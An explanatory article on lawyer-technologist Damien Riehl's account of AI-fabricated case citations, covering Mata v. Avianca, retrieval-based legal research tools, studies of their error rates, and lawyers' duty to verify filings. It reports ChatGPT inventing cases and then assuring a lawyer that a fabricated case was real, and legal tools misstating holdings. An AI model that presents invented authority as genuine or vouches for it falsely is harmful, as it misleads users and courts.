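# Damien Riehl on AI-fabricated case citations and lawyers' duty to verify

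## Who is Damien Riehl, and what did he say about Mata v. Avianca?

Damien Riehl is an American lawyer and programmer who works on legal research software at Clio, which sells software to law firms. Since 2023 he has spoken often about fabricated citations, which are references in court papers to decisions that do not exist. Lawyers have copied them from AI tools and filed them without looking them up. Riehl argues that the tools invent decisions mainly when they answer without consulting real law, and that products that find the law first nearly eliminate the problem. He also argues that the profession's existing rules require lawyers to check what they file. His usual example in 2023 was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan in which two lawyers relied on six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

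According to his biography at Clio, Riehl has been a lawyer since 2002 and a coder since 1985. He clerked for the chief judges of state and federal courts, then spent more than a decade in complex litigation. In Seyfarth's *Best of Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a law firm's podcast, he described representing victims of Bernie Madoff and suing JP Morgan over the mortgage crisis. He left practice in 2015 for Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, after pitching it an idea for legal software. He then worked in cybersecurity at Stroz Friedberg. By September 2019 he was at Fastcase, a legal research service that competes with Westlaw and LexisNexis, according to Legal Talk Network's *Damien Riehl*, a list of his podcast appearances. Fastcase merged with the legal database company vLex in March 2023, and Clio bought vLex in 2025, for a billion dollars according to 3 Geeks and a Law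 Blog. Riehl also chairs the AI committee of the Minnesota State Bar Association.

Riehl has a commercial interest in the argument. Vincent, the AI research product that vLex launched in October 2023 and Clio now sells, is the kind of tool he recommends. In Clio's *The Intersection of AI, Legal Reasoning, and Access to Justice*, he said he spends his mornings building with the product team and his afternoons talking to customers.

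### How a language model invents a citation

A brief asks a judge to rule a certain way largely because earlier courts have done so. Each claim about the law therefore comes with a citation that tells readers where to find the supporting decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which should be on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The judge and the other side can look up the decision and check whether it holds what the brief claims. If the citation leads to a different case, the claim is unsupported.

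ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on text that writes by predicting what comes next. A May 2023 news report in the AI Incident Database described it as guessing which fragments of text should follow others. Case citations are easy to imitate this way because they follow an unusually regular pattern of two party names, a number, an abbreviation, another number, a court and a year. A model can learn that pattern and fill it in without looking up a case. A speaker in the Institute for Justice's *Short Circuit 313 Transcript* (2024) said of the Avianca citations that they "were statistically likely answers; they weren't factual answers." False content that an AI tool presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

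The fake cases in *Mata* contain roughly the kind of errors one would expect from software that assembles likely fragments with no source to check them against. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) checked citations in one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and recorded what actually appears at the locations cited. "Varghese" cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name, but it is in volume 516 of the United States Reports. "Varghese" also cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* at volume 330 of the Bankruptcy Reporter, but the real decision of that name is in volume 330 of the Federal Reporter. Both citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong series, page, court and year.

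The text of the opinion is similar. It names three real appellate judges, one of whom sits on a different circuit. It opens with a wrongful death claim brought by Susan Varghese, then describes Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. His Chapter 7 bankruptcy later becomes a Chapter 13 bankruptcy, and the opinion breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", but a reader who saw only an excerpt could mistake the opinion for a real one.

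### The case

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his left knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and, in January 2023, asked the judge to dismiss it as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for claims. Mata's lawyers wanted legal authority for the argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

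Steven Schwartz did the research and writing. He had practised for about thirty years, by his own account always in state court. He was not admitted to the federal court in Manhattan, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. Their firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account and used Fastcase, on a plan with limited access to federal cases. Schwartz tried it, found nothing, and turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and thought was a "super search engine".

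Schwartz first prompted ChatGPT to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. The response gave general statements of law but no cases. He then asked for cases, with prompts such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and the chatbot, in Judge Castel's words, "complied by making them up". Schwartz had only excerpts of the decisions when he quoted them in the brief of 1 March 2023. LoDuca read the brief for flow and grammar, then signed it under penalty of perjury without looking up any of the authorities it cited.

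Avianca's lawyers, who specialised in aviation law, replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers neither withdrew the brief nor explained it. The judge could not find the cases either, and on 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine of the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Schwartz then asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases and got partial versions, according to his later explanation, which Mind Matters quoted in *Lawyer Hammered for Using ChatGPT* (2023). On 25 April Mata's lawyers filed these as excerpts from an unnamed "online database". Six of the decisions they attached did not exist, and they admitted that they could not find *Zicherman*.

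On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions. No one admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May, when Schwartz did so in an affidavit. It included screenshots in which he asked the chatbot whether "Varghese" was a real case and it answered that it was. The affidavit suggested that he had asked before filing, and so had reason to believe the cases were real. In a second declaration, on 6 June, he said the exchange took place after the judge's 4 May order, when the brief and the fake opinions were already before the court. If so, the chatbot's reassurance cannot explain either filing. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

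*Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them into citing* (Neumeister, 2023), an Associated Press report on the 8 June hearing, included a description of the episode as the first documented instance of potential misconduct of its kind. On 22 June, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion, enclosing the sanctions order and the fake opinion. The firm said it would comply but disagreed with the finding of bad faith, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

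### What the court punished

In his first paragraph, Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". He grouped ChatGPT with junior lawyers, encyclopedias and databases as sources of help whose output the signing lawyer must still check. He based that duty on Rule 11, the federal rule under which a signature on a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on reasonable inquiry. LoDuca's case shows most clearly that Castel was not punishing the use of AI. LoDuca never used ChatGPT, but Castel still found that he had acted in bad faith, because he signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited and then swore to an affidavit he knew nothing about.

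The findings against Schwartz are narrower than most retellings suggest, because Castel based the violation on the affidavit of 25 April, not the original brief. By then Schwartz had searched for "Varghese" without finding it, had read Avianca's complaint that it could not find the cases, and had understood that the judge could not find them either. He disclosed none of this. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," Castel wrote. He added that if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April, the record "would look quite different".

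Procedure partly explains this emphasis. Avianca had not asked for sanctions. The judge raised them himself, which under his circuit's law required proof of subjective bad faith, a higher bar than carelessness. If Avianca had moved for sanctions and the lawyers had not withdrawn the filing within the 21 days the rule allows, unreasonable conduct alone could have been enough. So the order is weak support for the view that an unchecked fake citation is harmless as long as the lawyer admits the mistake.

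### Riehl's diagnosis

Riehl had outlined his explanation three weeks before Schwartz's brief. In a podcast episode that the directory Podknife (2023) dates to 8 February, he sorted the legal uses of language models into three types, which Gebauer and Lambert summarised in *The Bullshitter, The Searcher, and The Researcher*. The "bullshitter" generates text with no sources. With the "searcher", the model drafts a brief and the user then has to find support for it. The "researcher", which Riehl expected to win, finds the cases and statutes first and writes from them.

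By the summer he had a name for the first approach. In TWiT's *Floss Weekly Episode 744 Transcript* (2023), recorded on 9 August, he reported that lawyers had begun to say "you really Schwartz that up", and he used the name as a verb himself: option one was "to Schwartz", meaning to ask ChatGPT, and option two was to search a legal database and have the model summarise what came back. ChatGPT, he said, was simply the wrong tool for legal research. He also pointed out that Schwartz had read only ChatGPT's invention and never an actual case. (He said that it had produced the entire case on request. The court record has only excerpts.)

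In October, Riehl demonstrated Vincent in 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *vLex's Damien Riehl on Examining vLex's New Vincent AI* (2023). He mentioned "our poor friend Steve Schwartz" and said ChatGPT had become "kind of neutered" on legal questions since the case. Its answers now headed in roughly the right direction, he said, but contained little that a lawyer could put in a filing.

His fullest account is the interview in Seyfarth's *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2023), published on 29 November. He said that a language model asked a question without a source document is "almost certain to hallucinate some", but that hallucinations are "next to zero" when it is given a document and asked whether the answer is in it. Schwartz asked for case law without supplying any, and on this view the invented cases were the ordinary result.

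Riehl's diagnosis explains well where the six decisions came from, and the chat history supports it in some detail. The fabrications began when Schwartz demanded cases. The diagnosis also explains the episode that the podcast's host, Steve Poor, raised with Riehl, in which ChatGPT confirmed that cases it had made up were real. Asking the same model whether "Varghese" is real, again with no source to consult, repeats option one, so the answer is no more reliable than the first. But "almost certain" is stronger than a single case can support, and Riehl's own remark in October shows that ChatGPT's behaviour was already changing.

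The choice of tool explains much less of what Castel objected to. A better tool would probably have kept "Varghese" out of the brief of 1 March, but it would not have made LoDuca read the authorities the brief cited. Nor does the choice of tool explain the six weeks of silence after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, the false claim of a vacation, or the affidavit. Schwartz could also have discovered the problem himself, because he knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and see the decision, and when he looked for "Varghese" he could not find it. Riehl repeats "trust but verify" in both autumn interviews, and in August he faulted Schwartz for not reading the case. But he presents verification mainly as something that good software makes quick, by showing the passage from the real case beside the answer, whereas Castel considered it a duty that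 Schwartz and LoDuca owed whatever software they had.

Schwartz started with Fastcase, the legal database Riehl had helped to build, but his firm's subscription did not cover enough federal law. One of the firm's remedies afterwards was to buy a bigger subscription. Riehl did not mention this in the Seyfarth interview. It supports his view that lawyers need real law in front of them, but it makes the error look less like the result of not knowing the right tool and more like the result of lacking sufficient access to it and using a free one instead.

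Castel also noted that the real decisions cited in the brief, apart from one and part of another, did not support the points they were cited for. Such citations are called misgrounded. Looking them up would have confirmed only that the decisions existed, so someone had to read the decisions to find the errors. Option two gives the model genuine text, which should prevent citations to nonexistent cases, but the model may still report that text incorrectly.

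## Does grounding answers in primary law stop false citations?

Riehl's case for legal research tools rests on his second option, in which a language model answers from documents it is given and not from memory. Nobody can paste a whole law library into a prompt, so software has to search for the relevant documents and pass them to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compared adding retrieval to moving from a closed-book setting to an open-book one in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study of legal research tools.

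### How Vincent builds an answer

Riehl went through the steps in his October 2023 demonstration on the podcast The Geek in Review. He asked Vincent about trade secret law in cases where former employees are accused of stealing customer lists.

The software first searches vLex's cases, statutes and regulations by a method called vector embedding. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so passages with similar meanings end up close together. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the nearest passages. In Riehl's example, a search for "car" also brings up cases about vans and trucks, which a keyword search would miss. He advised users to keep questions short, because few cases will be close in meaning to a whole paragraph of caveats.

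In the demonstration, the search found 42 cases and Vincent reviewed 15 of them. It took a block quotation from each source, and a language model then scored how well the quotation answered the question. Vincent hid anything that scored below 70%, which left 14 cases and six pieces of commentary, such as bar journal articles. In the Seyfarth interview, Riehl spoke only of 20 cases. From these sources the model wrote a memo with a short answer at the top, a paragraph on each case, and a list of exceptions. vLex prompts the model to list exceptions because language models tend to produce the answers users want to hear. The quoted passages appear beside the memo so a lawyer can compare the two.

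Only those passages come straight from the database. The language model does the scoring and the writing, and it can get either wrong.

Riehl has since described several refinements, including tagging documents by subject. He volunteers for the SALI Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes a free list of more than 14,000 labels for legal concepts. If documents carry these labels, software can first pull out every motion to dismiss a contract claim in one federal district, which might leave a language model with 25 documents to work from. The labels also group different names for the same thing, such as "motion to dismiss" and California's "demurrer".

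Rule-based software, which Riehl calls symbolic AI, can apply the tags. He told The Geek in Review that it identifies a type of motion with 99.6% certainty, and that vector search is probably less precise. He said the best results come from using both, with the tags selecting the right kind of document and vector search finding similar facts. He told Clio that the resulting hallucination rate is "close to zero".

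By February 2026, when Riehl appeared on the Lawyerist Podcast (2026), Vincent and a sister product called Clio Work were running 35 prompts behind each legal question. Some of these prompts instruct the model not to rely on overruled decisions. Clio keeps the prompts secret, so Riehl suggested that lawyers compare the output with that of rival products and trust what looks like good reasoning. That is a poor way to catch bad citations, though it may be a fair way to choose between writing styles. "Varghese" also looked like a real case to the lawyer who filed it.

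### What retrieval prevents and what it misses

One answer that Magesh and colleagues collected from Lexis+ AI, the research product of vLex's competitor LexisNexis, illustrates most of the possible errors. The question was whether police may search a car without a warrant when the driver cannot produce identification. According to the answer, a limited search for a hidden wallet is reasonable. It described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as upholding such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*.

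If a lawyer had put the same question to a chatbot with no access to documents, it could easily have invented a case with a plausible name, volume and page number, as happened to Schwartz. Retrieval makes this much less likely. *Arturo D.* and *Lopez* are both real cases, and the citation to *Lopez* leads to that case.

But *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, so the answer presented an overruled case as current law and cited the decision that overruled it as support. A lawyer who checked only that *Lopez* existed would have found nothing wrong. Even a genuine quotation beside the answer might not have helped if it came from a paragraph where the court described the old rule before abandoning it.

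The search could also have missed *Lopez* altogether. The advice would then have been wrong even though every case in the answer was real, and even if the summary of *Arturo D.* was fair. A panel of quoted passages shows only cases that the search found. Riehl's hidden prompts on overruled cases address this danger, but they can work only if the model receives the later decision or a note of it. He gave no figures for how often they succeed.

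Retrieval does help with recent changes in the law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes an exam answer in which OpenAI's o3 model applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule on deference to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A database updated daily would contain the new decision, but the search would still have to find it and the model would have to use it.

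Magesh and colleagues give several reasons these steps are harder in law than elsewhere. Passages with similar wording may come from the wrong state or decade. Some questions can't be answered from a single document. A model may also have been trained on so much text about a general rule that it applies the rule even when the retrieved document sets out an exception.

They also found errors that are harder to excuse. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. In another answer, it attributed to a court something only the defendant had done. It also invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, it named a real case decided by a different judge. So retrieval does not entirely prevent invention, at least in 2024 products.

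### How often legal research tools went wrong

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They did not test Vincent. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

The researchers ran 202 questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned law that varies by place or changes over time. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools failed. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, assessed 48 of the answers and agreed on 85% of them.

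The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By that standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on roughly one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and with proper support, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI did so for only 19%, mainly because 62% of its answers were refusals or lacked citations. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers instead of primary law, so it is not quite the kind of tool Riehl recommends.

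Retrieval clearly helped, but one in six is far from zero. That does not necessarily contradict Riehl, who said "next to zero" when explaining that the model does not make up the text of the cases. The Stanford figures also include real cases that a tool misdescribed, so they are not a rate of invented cases.

Some of Riehl's competitors have used "hallucination" in the same narrow sense. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues considered true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. They pointed out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard. They also argued that misdescribed cases can be more dangerous than invented ones because they are harder to spot. The broader definition is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether to rely on an answer, because a brief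 that cites *Lopez* for the rule in *Arturo D.* is wrong whether or not the error is called a hallucination.

A longer answer also contains more statements that could be false, which the researchers thought might partly explain Westlaw's higher rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, while those of Lexis+ AI averaged 219. Riehl told the Lawyerist Podcast that Vincent can produce a 65-page memo in about a minute and a half. If such a memo made 400 statements about the law and one in 200 was wrong, it would still contain two errors that somebody would have to find.

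The percentages are now out of date. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material, wrote in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (June 2026) that it was "foolish and cringe" to keep citing the study against vendors, because both legal tools and general models had become much better. He was just as dismissive of the idea that retrieval, or anything else, had ended hallucinations. Newer products still make mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) mentions a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel in which a federal appeals court found errors that April.

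### The trial that tested Vincent

The best evidence on Vincent itself comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial that compared law students using Vincent, OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, had no legal database attached.

The 127 students (137 in Clio's account of the trial) came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two unaided, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school. The researchers randomly matched tools to tasks. The six tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

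LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reported that researchers found three hallucinations in the work students did with Vincent, 11 in the work they did with o1-preview, and four in the work they did unaided. If everyone finished every task, about 254 assignments were done each way, or one hallucination for every 85 assignments with Vincent and one for every 23 with o1-preview.

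This appears close to what Riehl promised, but the counts are very small. vLex's press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), announced that Vincent hallucinates less than humans do, based on three errors by Vincent and four by humans. One more error by Vincent would have erased the difference. The published abstract says only that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations". The gap between the two tools, three errors against 11, is stronger evidence, though not conclusive. If the tools were equally prone to error and each error were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

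The trial also measured the students' finished work, not Vincent's output, so a misread case that a student noticed and corrected would not have been counted. This makes the result more relevant to practice, since Riehl too expects lawyers to check what the software produces. But the trial doesn't show how often Vincent errs when nobody checks, which is what "next to zero" seems to describe. Some of the tasks, such as the non-disclosure agreement, also hardly tested citations.

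Few hallucinations did not mean more accurate work. Both tools made the students faster and their writing clearer and better organised, but LawNext reported mixed evidence that either improved accuracy. The exception was o1-preview, which improved accuracy when the task centred on one document supplied with the assignment. That fits Riehl's theory fairly well, although the general-purpose model benefited, not the product he helps build.

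vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access but did not fund the research. The money came from the two law schools and two law firms, one of which was Robins Kaplan, where Riehl used to practise.

A smaller review also looked at omissions, which the trial's hallucination counts leave out. In *AI Product Review for Solo Practitioners and Small Firms*, published on the Nevada bar's website, Aldous, Hooge and colleagues (2024) gave Vincent 3.75 out of 5 for accuracy. They thought it did well on basic research but struggled with complex questions. It sometimes missed important material, such as administrative decisions, and in surveys of several states it gave general overviews instead of specific statutes. They published no error counts, so the score is only an informed impression.

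### Chatbots that search the web

Vincent nearly had a more direct test. In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to several AI products and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that vLex agreed to enter Vincent but withdrew before publication. A spokesperson said the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

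Vals allows any company to withdraw before publication, and withdrawing does not prove that a product did badly. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggested that the big brands have more to lose from a small shortfall. Still, the explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because Vincent is sold for legal research and the questions came from large law firms that Vals had asked for typical research questions. Because companies can withdraw, the public sees scores only from those willing to release them.

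According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT with web search scored 80% for accuracy, while the three remaining legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81%. LawNext reports that the lawyers scored 71%. For the quality of their sources, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Vals attributed this difference to the legal products' access to legal databases.

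These results complicate Riehl's contrast, which he drew from the ChatGPT of 2023. LLRX cites an earlier Stanford study in which that year's models, working from memory, gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about court cases. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is also using retrieval-augmented generation, with the open web as its source. A legal research tool still has better sources and better checks on whether a case is still good law, but this advantage is smaller than the gap Riehl first described. In February 2026 he was still telling the Lawyerist Podcast that someone who asks "the AI" a legal question today will get a batch of made-up cases.

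He may be right about some uses. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law in the Vals test, it would display a warning that it had not found it and then answer from its training anyway. A user who skips the warning would be relying on an ungrounded answer. The test also did not count invented cases separately. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on it, told Artificial Lawyer that it had left out research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. The answers date from July 2025, so they probably understate what current chatbots can do.

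### What vendors promise now

Charlotin checked old versions of vendors' websites for changes in their promises. Until mid-2024, vLex said on its main page for Vincent that drawing on its own collection would "ensure only real cases and materials are referenced". The company later replaced this with advice to "trust but verify", a phrase Riehl had been using since the product's launch. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free" citations to "Trustworthy" ones. By contrast, Charlotin found little sign that Harvey, another legal AI firm, had ever promised perfect output, and noted that it had published its own hallucination rate.

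Charlotin looked only at written marketing and suspected that salespeople had been more optimistic. In 2024, a vLex speaker on the Institute for Justice podcast explained retrieval and said of Vincent and its competitors that "these tools don't hallucinate", which suggests that Charlotin was right.

Riehl's employer, Clio, no longer goes that far. Its 2026 page *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* says that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations and that no current AI system can. It says that with retrieval, lawyers should worry less about invented authorities and more about real ones that the software misdescribes or misapplies. This is a considerable concession from a company that sells such a tool, and it matches the Stanford researchers' findings.

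Riehl has also become more precise. On the Lawyerist Podcast, he claimed that the quoted passages beside a Vincent memo are 100% reliable because they come from a database search rather than AI. He did not claim this for the memo itself, which he said lawyers should check as they would an associate's work.

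## What must a lawyer check, and do existing rules already require it?

On the Lawyerist Podcast, host Stephanie Everett asked Riehl how a lawyer could be comfortable relying on prompts that Clio keeps secret. He answered with what he called the duck test, which he learned from Daza Greenwood, a friend at MIT. If an answer looks like reasoning, Riehl said, "then it's probably reasoning." He judges the answer alone because even the researchers who build language models cannot see how a model reaches it.

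Everett objected that lawyers like certainty. Riehl replied that her brain was a black box to him too, yet he trusted her because what she said made sense, and that a partner knows no more about what goes on inside an associate's head. Everett answered that an associate's weak work often looks weak, but AI output sounds confident and sometimes turns out to be wrong as soon as someone checks it.

That difference limits the duck test severely, because nobody can tell from a fluent argument alone whether the case behind it exists.

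Even with this test, Riehl expects lawyers to check the work. He said "trust but verify" applies to associates and to every tool, and that what matters is whether the tool makes verifying "dead simple". Vincent links each passage it quotes to the full decision. Riehl thinks this makes its work easier to check than an associate's, because an associate may mistype a quotation or copy it from the wrong case.

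Riehl changed the slogan to "trust and verify" in an undated conversation with Clio's chief executive, in which he still introduced himself as working for vLex. He said that lawyers who see genuine text every time build "a virtuous cycle of trust". The older version seems safer. A lawyer who has found 50 answers sound will probably read the next one less closely, and the errors that remain in a good tool are the ones that take close reading to find.

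The quoted passages also cover only part of what a lawyer must check, as the *Lopez* example showed. Lawyers usually use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing or overruling a case, to check whether the case is still good law. Everett said she had never trusted even a headnote, the publisher's summary printed above a decision, and reads every case she cites. But some lawyers rely on headnotes and skip the opinions, and Gunder (2024), in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, notes that Black's Law Dictionary has an entry for this kind of "headnote lawyer".

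### The duties that already apply

Rule 11, which Castel applied in *Mata*, covers papers filed in federal civil cases, and many states have a version of it. Most federal courts judge the required inquiry objectively, by what a competent lawyer would have found, so sincerely believing that a fake case is real is no defence.

Lawyers also answer to the authorities that license them, which mostly follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which an official comment extends to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and requires the lawyer to correct one already made. Because the prohibition covers only knowing falsehoods, a lawyer who files an invented case in good faith has probably not broken it, but must correct the record on learning the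 truth. In *Mata*, the rule applies more clearly to the weeks of silence than to the original brief.

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 deal with supervision. Partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules, and that the conduct of nonlawyers who work for them is compatible with those rules. Rule 5.3 was written with people in mind, such as paralegals and outside contractors.

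A working group chaired by Riehl applied the same duty to software. The Minnesota State Bar Association appointed the group in early 2023 to study whether AI tools might be practising law without a licence. Its ten members included lawyers from private firms, a legal aid organisation and a malpractice insurer. The association's assembly adopted the group's report, *Implications of Large Language Models (LLMs) on the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2024), on 20 June 2024.

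The group concluded that Minnesota's conduct rules "already offer good guidance" on language models. It said some of those rules protect clients from risk and others benefit them, for example through lower fees. To protect clients from risk, it wrote, lawyers must ensure that AI output is accurate, keep client information confidential, and supervise any work they delegate "to both humans and to machines".

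The group introduced each of these duties with "of course" and gave little explanation. It did not describe what checking for accuracy involves or whether some tools need less of it. Its list of relevant rules includes competence and supervision but leaves out Rule 3.3, perhaps because the group focused mainly on unlicensed practice, not court filings. It saw "no need to re-create the wheel" and referred lawyers to principles from an MIT task force, including human oversight of everything an AI tool produces. So the report adds a state bar's backing to Riehl's view that the duty already exists, but it gives lawyers little guidance on how to check citations.

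### Does a better tool need less checking?

Five weeks later, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued more detailed guidance, Formal Opinion 512. The full text appears in Browning and Brescia's teaching materials, *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. Susan Humiston, who directs the office that investigates complaints against Minnesota lawyers, recommended the opinion to the state's lawyers. Minnesota generally follows the relevant Model Rules, as Humiston (2024) explained in *Ethics guidance for generative AI use*.

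The committee wrote that the amount of checking a competent lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. It gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a sample of the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract. The committee added that a tool designed for legal practice "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience gives good reason to rely on it.

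That allows lawyers to check Vincent less than ChatGPT for some work. A lawyer who wants a list of possible arguments or a first impression of an unfamiliar field does not need to look up every authority before reading on.

For court filings, however, the committee wrote in the opinion that duties to the court require lawyers to review AI output before submitting it, including the analysis and the citations. They must correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and omissions of controlling authority. The committee made no exception here for legal research tools. It also warned that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can involve misrepresentation under Rule 8.4(c), which prohibits dishonest conduct. Humiston read the opinion the same way, and told lawyers to review all output that goes into work for a court "just as you would any other sources you cite".

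Good experience with a tool is also weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems. Suppose one citation in 50 is wrong and the errors are independent. A lawyer who checked 30 citations would have a better than even chance of finding no errors. If the lawyer then stopped checking, a brief with 20 citations would have a one in three chance of containing a bad one. Sampling works well for contract summaries when a small error in one does little harm, but it works badly for citations because a single false one can bring a sanction.

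In *California Courts Send Clear Message*, the law firm Jenner & Block takes the strict view that lawyers should verify output from ChatGPT and from LexisNexis's AI in exactly the same way. Its reasoning is partly wrong. It warned that one in five citations from leading legal tools may be fabricated, but the Stanford error rates it relied on don't measure how often the tools invent cases. The advice is still sound for anything a lawyer files. A legal research tool should make fewer errors and make them quicker to find, but the lawyer has to check every citation regardless.

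### *Nuvola v. Wright*

A case in Minnesota, Riehl's own state, shows existing rules being applied. In 2025 Frederic Knaak, a lawyer with decades of experience, was representing the defendant in a long-running landlord and tenant dispute for free. His brief asking the court to send the dispute to arbitration cited several cases that did not exist. Judge Laurie Miller discovered this when she looked up the cases after the hearing. On 20 November she issued the Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board*.

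Knaak admitted that he had used generative AI to draft the brief and had not checked its citations. He said he had given the program published cases he had found himself and had expected it to cite those. The case proves little about retrieval, though it appears to count against Riehl's 2023 statement that hallucinations are "next to zero" when a model has a document to work from. Miller's order does not name the program, and it is ambiguous about what Knaak supplied. It refers to case law at one point and only to citations at another, and a program given only a list of citations would have had no text to read.

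Judge Miller found that Knaak had violated Minnesota's version of Rule 11, and a similarly worded state statute, by failing to check the citations before filing. She made no finding of bad faith and called his contrition genuine. She fined him $1,000 and ordered him to give five presentations to lawyers or law students on the dangers of AI in legal work. She also referred him to the state's lawyer discipline board because the unchecked brief raised a question about his competence under Rule 1.1. In September, another judge of the same court had imposed a $5,000 sanction on a lawyer who cited fake law in one brief and failed to correct it in the next.

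Miller was more specific than the Minnesota working group about what lawyers must do. At a minimum, they must remove nonexistent cases. They should also make sure citations to real cases are accurate and do not misstate the facts or holdings. She noted that lawyers have had citation-checking services since 1873, and that Westlaw now sells one that lists the authorities in an uploaded brief. She wrote that a faster check of that kind shows how little effort the duty can take, but she did not endorse it as a replacement for the traditional check. Her own method was to look up and read the key cases.

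Miller also criticised the other side's lawyer, who had not looked up Knaak's cases because he thought he had the winning argument. She did not sanction him, but reminded lawyers that they must do a basic check of their opponents' citations too. "The Court should not be left as the last line of defense," she wrote. Riehl's advice is mostly about checking one's own tool, but a lawyer who follows it perfectly can still receive invented cases in an opponent's brief.

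### Do courts need new rules for AI?

Several federal judges decided in 2023 that the existing rules were not enough. On 30 May, three days after *The New York Times* reported on *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted against printed case reports or traditional legal databases. He named Harvey, a legal product, alongside ChatGPT, but allowed lawyers to argue that a particular platform was reliable enough for an exemption. Within ten days three more judges had issued orders with different requirements. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, generative or not. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required parties to say which generative AI tool they had used and how. Judge Stephen Vaden of the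 Court of International Trade asked lawyers to identify the passages that AI had helped to draft and to certify that they had not exposed confidential business information.

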